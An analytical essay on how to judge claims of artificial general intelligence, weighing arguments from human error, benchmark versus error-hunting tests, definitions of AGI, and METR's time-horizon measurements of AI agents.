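Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow human patterns. They expect even very capable systems to fail at some tasks that look easy. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure nor an excellent score on one task, or a small range of tasks, can establish how generally able a system is. Passing an IQ test shows only that a model can solve the kind of puzzle in IQ tests.

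The rule does not excuse a system that fails at many different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, so widespread failure counts directly against a system's having it. They do not specify how much failure is too much. They think any threshold would be arbitrary, because there is no neutral way to list all possible tasks and weigh them against one another. They would therefore not say that AGI has arrived, as Chen and colleagues do, or that it has not, as critics do. *Turing cycles* makes a similar complaint about the *Nature* article, calling human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" that a machine can have in one sense and lack in another.

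The comparison with optical illusions is also incomplete, because people can correct for illusions. Two equal lines may still look unequal after we measure them, but we trust the ruler. Many people who learn about an illusion are on their guard the next time. An ordinary classifier has no comparable way to check its output. A critic can therefore accept that people have blind spots and still object to a system that cannot work around its own.

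### Standards that most people fail

If "human-level" means the level that people reach, a test that most people fail cannot measure it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on a forum about rationality and AI, applies this argument to definitions that require a machine to do anything that any human can do. That includes whatever Einstein could do, so although the requirement sounds like ordinary human ability, no single person meets it, just as nobody meets Walsh's standard.

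A test can exclude most people even if it asks for nothing exceptional. Burnell and colleagues think that a system below the human median on even one of their ten faculties has significant weaknesses. Half of all people are below the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, the share of people at or above the median on all ten would be:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}$$

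If the ten faculties were independent, about 0.1% of people would score above the median in all of them. The real share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. More than nine in ten people would still have at least one weakness by this measure. Burnell and colleagues do not make above-median scores in every faculty a pass mark for AGI, but anyone who did would be asking for more than most people can do.

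Some readers disagreed with the forum post's conclusion. One replied that the interesting things humanity does are beyond most people, and that the people who wrote about the dangers of AGI for years had in mind something far more capable than an average adult. That is a reasonable argument for a demanding definition of AGI, but supporters of that definition should not then describe the target as typical human ability.

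Another reader noted that most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a decent game. He proposed comparing the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in the task. This standard stays within human reach, but a machine can still fall short of it on tasks that most people have never tried. The proposal requires a new human baseline for every task, however, and very few benchmarks include scores from people with a month of practice.

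### Reliability and the process behind an answer

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, and Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and give a longer version of their reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that general intelligence has always meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and that good results on familiar tests are not enough to show it.

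Pointing out that humans also make mistakes does not answer this objection, which concerns how often mistakes happen and does not require perfection. A system could make only the kinds of mistakes that people make, but make them more often and so be less reliable.

But the critics also have to show that current systems are less reliable. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of companies profit much from it. This evidence is indirect, because companies may be slow to adopt a reliable system or may make money from an unreliable one. Chen and colleagues had already rejected profitability as a measure of intelligence. According to Johnson, they also complain that industry demands perfect reliability, which nobody demands of an individual person. That is a fair objection to demanding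 perfection, but Marcus's definition of AGI requires only reliability comparable to a human's or better.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people in other ways. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports that Capraro made this argument one of his three main objections to recent claims of AGI.

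The pigeons are a good reason not to infer too much from one skill, but a weaker reason to dismiss a system with many skills, because each further success rules out some of the simpler explanations. If a pigeon could also sort the photographs by the people's moods and by who was probably related to whom, simple explanations would be much harder to defend. The breadth that Chen and colleagues describe therefore provides some of the evidence that the critics want from an account of the process.

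### Why it matters how a system produced its answer

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a deeper objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He asked readers to imagine a huge table listing a sensible reply to everything anyone might type. A computer that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but it would have no intelligence of its own, because the intelligence would belong to whoever filled in the table.

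Nobody could build such a table. Even if conversations contained only 100 characters, each a letter or a space, there would be 27 to the power of 100 of them, or about 10 to the power of 143. The observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible in practice, but says this does not affect his point that good answers do not by themselves amount to intelligence.

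If so, Chen and colleagues cannot infer intelligence from a machine's behaviour exactly as they would from a person's. Maudlin compares the inference to buying fruit. In an ordinary shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had been making convincing fake apples, we would want to look more closely, and it would not be prejudiced to do so.

The rules of probability show why he has a point. Let A mean that the test-taker has the general ability in question, and let E be the result of the test. Then:

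$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The left side gives the odds of general ability after we see the result, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. The last fraction is how likely the result is with the ability, divided by how likely it is without it.

Suppose we think a person and a machine each have even odds of having an ability, and both pass a hard exam that a test-taker with the ability would pass 90% of the time. A person who lacked the ability and couldn't cheat might pass 1% of the time, so passing raises the person's odds to 90 to 1. A machine that lacked it might still pass 45% of the time because it had trained on thousands of similar questions, so passing raises the machine's odds only to 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how an examiner can apply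 one standard of evidence and reach different conclusions from the same score.

Maudlin's principle also weakens some criticisms of machines. If an adult who can spell miscounts the letters in "strawberry", we might worry about that person's health. A language model reads tokens, not single letters, so it may miscount even if it is very capable. Once we know this, the mistake is weaker evidence about its general ability. Anyone who discounts a model's successes because of how it was trained should also discount some of its failures because of how it was designed.

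Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him that a machine was intelligent if it worked very differently from a person. He said performance alone could not. The fruit example does not support a position this strong, because a shopper who keeps testing an apple by cutting it open, smelling it and planting its seeds will eventually have good reason to think it is real. Turing had recommended similar testing for people, noting that examiners use spoken questioning to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

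In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

People might one day fail that test too. If neuroscientists explained everything we do in terms of nerve cells, it would be strange to conclude that we had never been intelligent. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Saying that a model solved an equation by predicting tokens explains little about how it worked out the answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars Vannacci criticises, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

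In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the claim of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can reject their conclusion. But the argument from human error does not depend on functionalism. It concerns only which mistakes do not disqualify a machine, so even someone who believes that no computer could ever think can accept it.

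### Knowing when one may be wrong

In another reply on Daily Nous, a commenter called nikolasdi wrote that a philosophy professor who answers specific questions can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, and he would bet that her real mistakes are mostly in those areas. He called a language model's mistakes "completely unpredictable" by comparison.

The ability to recognize doubtful answers can matter more than the number of mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. Each marks 25 answers as doubtful, and a client checks only those and corrects any errors.

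| | Adviser with good self-knowledge | Adviser who marks answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers marked as doubtful | 15 | 5 |
| Mistakes left after checking | 5 | 15 |
| Share of unmarked answers that are wrong | 7% | 20% |

The second adviser leaves the client with three times as many mistakes. A test that counted only correct answers would give both advisers 80%.

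Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite some evidence of such a difference. They report that in Loru and colleagues' study of news outlets, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while models tended to answer confidently even when the material included warnings of uncertainty.

This does not show that people know their limits in general. Chen and colleagues could use false memories as an example because they feel like real ones. *Humans and AI hallucinate*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, notes that people are largely unaware of the biases that distort their thinking. The professor is also a favourable example, since training teaches academics where their expertise ends. She might be much worse at judging her limits in investing or driving.

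The commenter's word "completely" is too strong, because models fail more often on some kinds of problem than on others. The study of news outlets covers only one kind of judgement and only models from 2025 or earlier.

### Which objections remain

The argument from human error refutes the view that a general intelligence must be infallible. It also means that a critic who treats a single mistake as decisive must explain how it differs from the mistakes people make.

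Critics can still object to how often a system makes mistakes, or to the kind it makes. Entering a wrong figure is a human error, but an accountant who does it every day is less likely to keep the job than one who does it once a year. A nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient should face a heavier penalty than one who misspells the drug's name.

A system may also fail at unpredictable moments, which makes its mistakes harder to catch than those of a person who slows down and asks for help. Or it may fail to correct itself. If a manager tells a new clerk that dates on a form begin with the day, the clerk will probably forget once or twice and then get it right. A system that apologises and then makes the same mistake on every form has a fault the clerk does not, even though the clerk's wrong dates look the same as the system's.

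None of these objections succeeds without evidence about a particular system and a stated group of people. Defenders need evidence too, because refuting a bad argument that a system is not AGI is not a reason to believe that it is. For example, a pocket calculator that divides 1 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 3 may show 0.9999999. People also make arithmetic mistakes, so this error does not prove that the calculator lacks general intelligence, but the calculator still lacks it because it can only do arithmetic.

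## Why do benchmark tests and error tests disagree about the same system?

A benchmark measures a system's average success rate on a sample of tasks, while in an error test a critic looks for one failure bad enough to disqualify the system. A system can therefore do very well on one and badly on the other, even if both testers did their work properly.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model could fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world "without making critical errors". If a tester gives one point per box, a return with 49 of 50 boxes right scores 98%, but the taxpayer may still owe a penalty if the wrong box is her income.

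### The number of questions

Suppose a system gets 0.1% of questions wrong, and one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely. On a 200-question test with a pass mark of 90%, it can make up to 20 mistakes and still pass. It makes 0.2 on average, so it is almost certain to pass, and it will get a perfect score about 82% of the time.

A critic who keeps asking will still catch it out. If p is the error rate and n is the number of questions, the chance of finding at least one mistake is:

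$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A system that gets 0.1% of questions wrong has a probability of 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, of making at least one error in 5,000 questions. A person who gets 1% of questions wrong reaches the same probability after 500.

| | System that errs 0.1% of the time | Person who errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the 200-question test | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
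| Chance of a mistake in 20 questions | 2% | 18% |
| Chance of a mistake in 500 questions | 39% | 99.3% |
| Chance of a mistake in 5,000 questions | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

A critic who asks the system 5,000 questions and the person 20 will almost certainly find a mistake by the system and probably none by the person, even though the person makes mistakes ten times as often. Something similar happens to any popular chatbot, because huge numbers of people use it and they are more likely to share a ridiculous answer than a correct one.

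Critics also choose their questions. A few of the trivial failures that Toby Walsh predicted in Information Age would prove him right, but they would not show how often Astra fails in ordinary use, because critics would have tested it where it seemed most likely to fail.

Benchmarks can miss infrequent errors. A system that is wrong 1.5% of the time would still get a perfect score on a 200-question test in about 1 out of 20 attempts. To show with about 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 1,000 questions, a tester would have to see it answer about 3,000 random questions without a mistake.

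### Failures that cluster

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes often cluster in one kind of task. Imagine two travel-booking systems that both score 98% on a benchmark. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other fails only the questions about time zones, which make up 2% of the benchmark. Booking a trip takes ten steps, and on an international trip one of them involves time zones.

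| | Random mistakes | Fails only at time zones |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 98% | 98% |
| Domestic trips booked correctly | 82% | 100% |
| International trips booked correctly | 82% | 0% |

An agency that sells only domestic trips should buy the system that can't handle time zones, but that system is useless to an agency that sells only international trips. Neither agency can use the benchmark score alone to decide which system to buy.

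Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare intelligence as a whole to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, according to ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?*. The comparison fits work that needs every ability, but a machine can often do a particular job without using its weakest ability. It also fits poorly with their own total score, in which full marks for mathematics make up for a zero elsewhere.

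Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, and the system fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without thinking them through. Huxiu blames poor judgement. A shop can survive many small mistakes at the till, but failing at a single monthly task, paying the rent, can close it.

### Predicting one ability from another

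A system with a jagged profile is far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Testers who know only a few of its scores can easily misjudge the rest.

Guessing one ability from another is safer with people than with AI systems, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, someone who beats about 98% of people at one has an 88% chance of being above average at the other.

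A machine's score in one area is a poorer guide to its other abilities than a person's is. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, that AI models can win gold at the mathematics olympiad, but almost anyone is better at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. More sums of the same kind would have added to his score without revealing this. Testers found out by changing the conditions, so that the person asking the question did not know the answer. The article also describes the opposite mistake, in which a capable test-taker looks stupid because the procedure is unfamiliar.

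### Copies that share a mistake

Independence also fails when many copies of one model do the same work. Suppose a tax office introduces a new form, and any reader has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it. Among 1,000 clerks who read it separately, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model all read it the same way, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do, which would make every return wrong.

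Checking also works less well when a copy of a model checks the model's work. If two clerks each miss 1% of errors independently, both will miss only about one error in 10,000. But a copy of the model may miss an error for the same reason that the original made it.

In practice, copies of the same model can give different answers to the same question. Engineers used this variation to get models through a million-move Tower of Hanoi by taking a vote among repeated calls on each move. Voting removes scattered mistakes, but it makes errors more likely when most copies give the same wrong answer.

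### Verdicts on real systems

The table in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The entries for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test are both "Prior GPT evidence", so each result comes from an earlier model. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

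According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the review separates direct results for Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. The society concludes that the published evidence does not yet justify calling Astra an AGI. Astra might pass many of the tests that nobody has given it, so a missing result should not be counted as a failure. But anyone whose definition requires all of these abilities cannot call Astra an AGI while some of the results are missing.

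The society also specifies which model did what. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Adding up the best results of several models does not describe any system that exists.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The gap may mean that Astra's abilities are uneven, or only that one test is harder than the other. To find out, testers would need to know how well people do on both. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimated Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

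Todd assessed the models of early 2026, before Astra existed, against three types of definition and answered no each time.

For definitions based on human-level ability, he compared the models with people who are skilled at each task, because employers don't hire people at random. He thought the models were superhuman at reading and recalling information, and as good as experts at programming tasks that take several hours. But he thought that nearly any person would do better at:

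- running projects that last longer than about two days
- visual tasks such as navigating websites or piloting a drone
- dealing with people who try to cheat them
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be

He started from GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. He expected newer models to do better, especially at memory, but doubted that they would reach 100%. He guessed that even 100% would not be enough, since some missing abilities are hard to benchmark. For OpenAI's economic definition, he asked whether employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and thought they clearly would not.

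Todd's argument resembles an error test, except that each failure he counts is a whole kind of task. Pointing out that people also make errors does little to rebut him, because most people can manage a week-long project. But he supports most of his list with examples rather than measurements of models and people, and some of it may be out of date. Huxiu reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to Astra, found that it could work on one complex job for several days. Huxiu adds that almost all such praise comes from people with early access or business ties to OpenAI.

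Forrester considers Astra to be AGI, under a definition it had published 13 months earlier. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts looked at learning, collaboration and toolmaking. They concede that Astra's learning lasts for only one session and that its collaboration is still unreliable, but their category of "competent AGI" allows for close supervision. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes Manolo Remiddi of Augmented Mind with the opposite requirement: "AGI is the point where you can trust the output without checking." Taken literally, his standard would exclude most employees. Another mistake by Astra would not change the minds of Forrester's analysts, because they already expect someone to check its work.

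### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grades the definitions themselves. He is a researcher in business administration, and he wanted to know which definitions could serve as a public standard, for example in a law or a contract. He rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Competent testers can agree on whether a system has passed, and it is possible to fail.
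- The definition fixes a broad range of tasks in advance, or requires success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system.
- It states whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions.
- It specifies the standard of comparison, including which humans.
- The threshold stays the same once results are known, and any revision applies only to later results.

He then records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies a success, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. He does not combine these into one score because that would hide the disagreements he wants to show.

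To try out the method, he takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The definitions give these results:

| Type of definition | What counts as an achievement | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better results than people on a set of tasks | Yes |
| Scale of capability, such as Google DeepMind's levels | A place on the scale | No |
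| Psychological testing, such as the ten abilities | A profile of abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition, such as Chollet's | Efficient learning of new skills | No |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's Charter | Replacing human labour | Unknown without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since "AGI" is not a useful category | Declines to answer yes or no |

The only definition that supports the claim is a poor public standard by his criteria. It rates low on breadth, autonomy and the choice of humans, partly because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. The economic definition partly meets each of the five criteria.

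Some of this outcome follows from the wording of the claim, because outperforming adults on "many" tasks cannot satisfy a definition that requires all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions by himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and says other people must apply the method before it counts as validated. He accepts that a different purpose would call for different ratings. For example, a definition meant to give early warning of danger can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in court.

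### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no system is general in an absolute sense. In this account, calling a system an AGI without further specification is undefined, like saying a town is ten kilometres away without saying from where. The claim has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how performance is measured, and what resources the system may use, such as time, memory and tools.

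He gives two ways to summarise performance over a task distribution, written μ, which describes how often each task occurs. One is the average:

$$G_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau)\right]$$

Here τ is a task drawn from the distribution and Π(τ) is the system's performance on it, from 0 to 1. The other is the highest level that the system reaches on all but a permitted share δ of the tasks:

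$$G_{\mu,\delta} = \sup\{\theta : P(\Pi(\tau) \geq \theta) \geq 1 - \delta\}$$

Suppose a system succeeds completely on 97% of tasks and fails completely on 3%. Its average is 97%. The other measure permits failures on a share δ of tasks, so it gives 100% if δ is 5% and zero if δ is 1%.

Majumdar calls a group of tasks a "cliff set" if the system fails at them and a tiny change in the task distribution is enough to include them. He proves that arbitrarily small changes of this kind can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on how the size of a change is measured, and he defines two distances for measuring it.

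Total variation distance measures changes in how often tasks occur. If a rule permits failure on 1% of tasks, a system that fails on 0.9% is disqualified when the tasks it fails become more common by 0.2 percentage points, even though its average score falls by at most 0.2 points. A change this small cannot disqualify a system that fails on only 0.1% of tasks.

Wasserstein distance measures how far the tasks themselves have to change. If every question has an almost identical version that the system gets wrong, slightly rewording each question could reduce the system's success rate from 100% to zero. Image classifiers fail in roughly this way when photographs are slightly altered. Majumdar's mathematics shows that such systems are possible, but testers have to find out whether a particular system is one of them.

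Majumdar also rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition, because people differ greatly, there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them, and they fail at large sums that are trivial for a computer. These are good reasons to reject the phrase on its own, but they do not rule out a precise comparison, such as whether a system does a stated list of tasks as well as the median accountant with the same time and software.

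His last result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The result rests on the same kind of mathematics Turing used to show that machines cannot answer some questions. Testers can still estimate, with a margin of error, how often a particular system succeeds on a stated set of tasks.

### What the two sides would have to fix

Suppose OpenAI's supporters and critics wanted to settle whether Astra prepares tax returns as well as people do. They could agree on a test like this one:

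| What they fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 3,000 returns drawn at random from last year's, including the rare kinds |
| Reference group | Working tax preparers with at least two years' experience |
| Conditions | The same documents, software and time limit for both |
| Permitted error rate | One wrong tax bill in 1,000 returns |
| Cost of errors | The money that clients would lose |
| Chance to correct errors | Both may question the client and revise the return before filing it |

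A critic who found one wrong bill would no longer win the argument, nor would a supporter who cited a good average over boxes. The critic could still show that the error rate is too high, or that the sample left out a kind of return that clients often bring. If the human preparers also exceeded the permitted error rate, both sides would learn that they had set a standard that ordinary professional work doesn't meet.

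Equal conditions matter because human ability depends heavily on tools. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that an expert with pencil and paper is far better at mathematics than one without, and better still with software. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a test in which a judge designs tasks and does not reveal them in advance to the AI or the human taking it. The judge can look for weaknesses as freely as any critic, but has to test the human in the same way.

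Counting mistakes is not enough if some cost much more than others. In 1,000 returns, one tax preparer might make 20 mistakes that cost clients $50 each, or $1,000 in total. Another might make only two mistakes that cost clients $10,000 each, or $20,000 in total. If a reviewer caught 95% of the expensive mistakes before filing, the second preparer's expected cost to clients would also fall to $1,000.

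A test's result can also depend on whether the system may ask questions. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models were asked to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site without asking anything. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which field the person wanted to enter. A benchmark that provided no answers to questions and gave no credit for unfinished work would have counted Astra's attempt as a failure.

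## How much does the permitted error rate change measured ability?

A tester who tolerates more failures will credit the same system with longer and harder tasks. METR, a non-profit research organisation, publishes time horizons that show how large this effect is. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

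### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about three seconds. Another, speeding up a program 30-fold when that program tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

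The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

Each AI model, in a harness that gave it tools, then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

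$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the length of the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.
- β (beta) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, at the length where p is 0.8. Neither figure is the time the model spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

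### From 50% to 80%

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks, a record when METR published it in late 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which older models had already roughly matched, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5 therefore looks like a large advance if it is allowed to fail half the time, but almost no advance if it is allowed to fail only one time in five.

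Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and this ratio stays the same, a later model would complete tasks of that length 80% of the time about 14 months after Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues found a slower average pace for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, which would make the delay two years.

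The formula also gives horizons for higher success rates. At 80%, (t/h) to the power of β is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99, so the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is seven seconds, which is about 11 doublings, or 45 months, below the 50% horizon.

The 99% figures are calculated from an assumed curve rather than measured. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a model may fail only one task in a hundred, one faulty answer key per hundred tasks would account for all the permitted failures.

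Even the 14-month estimate is rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons lies almost entirely in the harder range, above 30 minutes. The extrapolation to 99% passes through the 2-to-30-minute range, where difficulty barely changes, so the number of doublings is a poor guide to how long progress will take.

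The ratio is different for a later model. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% horizon off METR's chart as about 4 hours. With the lower figure, the ratio is at least 5.2 and the delay is at least nine months.

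The 80% figure had also risen nearly sevenfold in less than five months. At a rate of one doubling every four months, it would have risen only a little more than twofold. The comparison is only approximate, because METR measured the two models on different versions of its suite and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. But it suggests that a 14-month delay could easily be too long.

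### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, every minute of a task, counted in human working time, carries the same risk of a failure that ends the attempt. An AI agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive element does:

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, since one half to the power of 0.32 is 0.8.

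Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, fits Ord's prediction well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR figures for it of about 55 minutes for tasks at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, far below the prediction.

The table applies both curves to a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. Only that horizon and the 27-minute figure come from METR. The delays assume that the horizon doubles every four months.

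| Required success rate | Task length, logistic curve | Delay | Task length, constant failure rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | None | 4 h 49 min | None |
| 80% | 27 min | 14 months | 1 h 33 min | 7 months |
| 90% | 7 min | 22 months | 44 min | 11 months |
| 95% | 2 min | 29 months | 21 min | 15 months |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 45 months | 4 min | 24 months |

The two curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nearly 40. So the 50% horizon alone is not enough to work out how long a task Opus 4.5 could be trusted with.

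Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his later view that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao argues that METR's curve cannot support this view, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

### Easy and hard tasks

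Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, are easy for a model and half are hard. Its half-life is 100 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. The risk of failure per hour stays constant during a task, so for each kind of task the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

For the two kinds of task together, the 80% horizon is 44 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4 hours 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. On short tasks, the model almost never fails the easy kind, so failures on the hard kind determine when overall success drops below 80%. On five-hour tasks, it fails nearly all the hard ones but still completes nearly all the easy ones, so overall success is close to 50%.

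Zhao proves that if a logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly that curve. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, and so does Mythos Preview, even on Naam's reading of 4 hours.

There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ in how often a model succeeds at them. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

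Repeated attempts can also help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task. The task length at which there is a 50% chance that both attempts succeed should then be half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the risk falls during the task, and more than half if it rises.

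When Zhao applied this test to five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested that the risk was neither constant nor falling. However, he relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, such as that a long task resembles a short one continued for longer. On METR's newer suite, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao says that settling the direction of the risk would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

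### The limits of METR's tasks

To place a model on the curve, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

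METR (2026) introduced its current suite of 228 tasks in January. Only five of them take people 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. New tasks have not solved this problem. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were still "getting harder to measure".

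METR's tasks also differ from most paid work. A computer can score all of them, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test may be able to restore it and continue, but the same mistake in a company's live system could cost more than the task was worth. METR acknowledged both differences, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers them serious enough that even the 80% figures are easy to overinterpret.

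Naam compared METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend to current models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

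Part of this gap arises because METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, while company staff know their own code. Naam notes that researchers had expected this difference to account for a factor of up to ten. Messier tasks probably explain much of the rest, though his comparison cannot separate their effect from errors in the extended trend.

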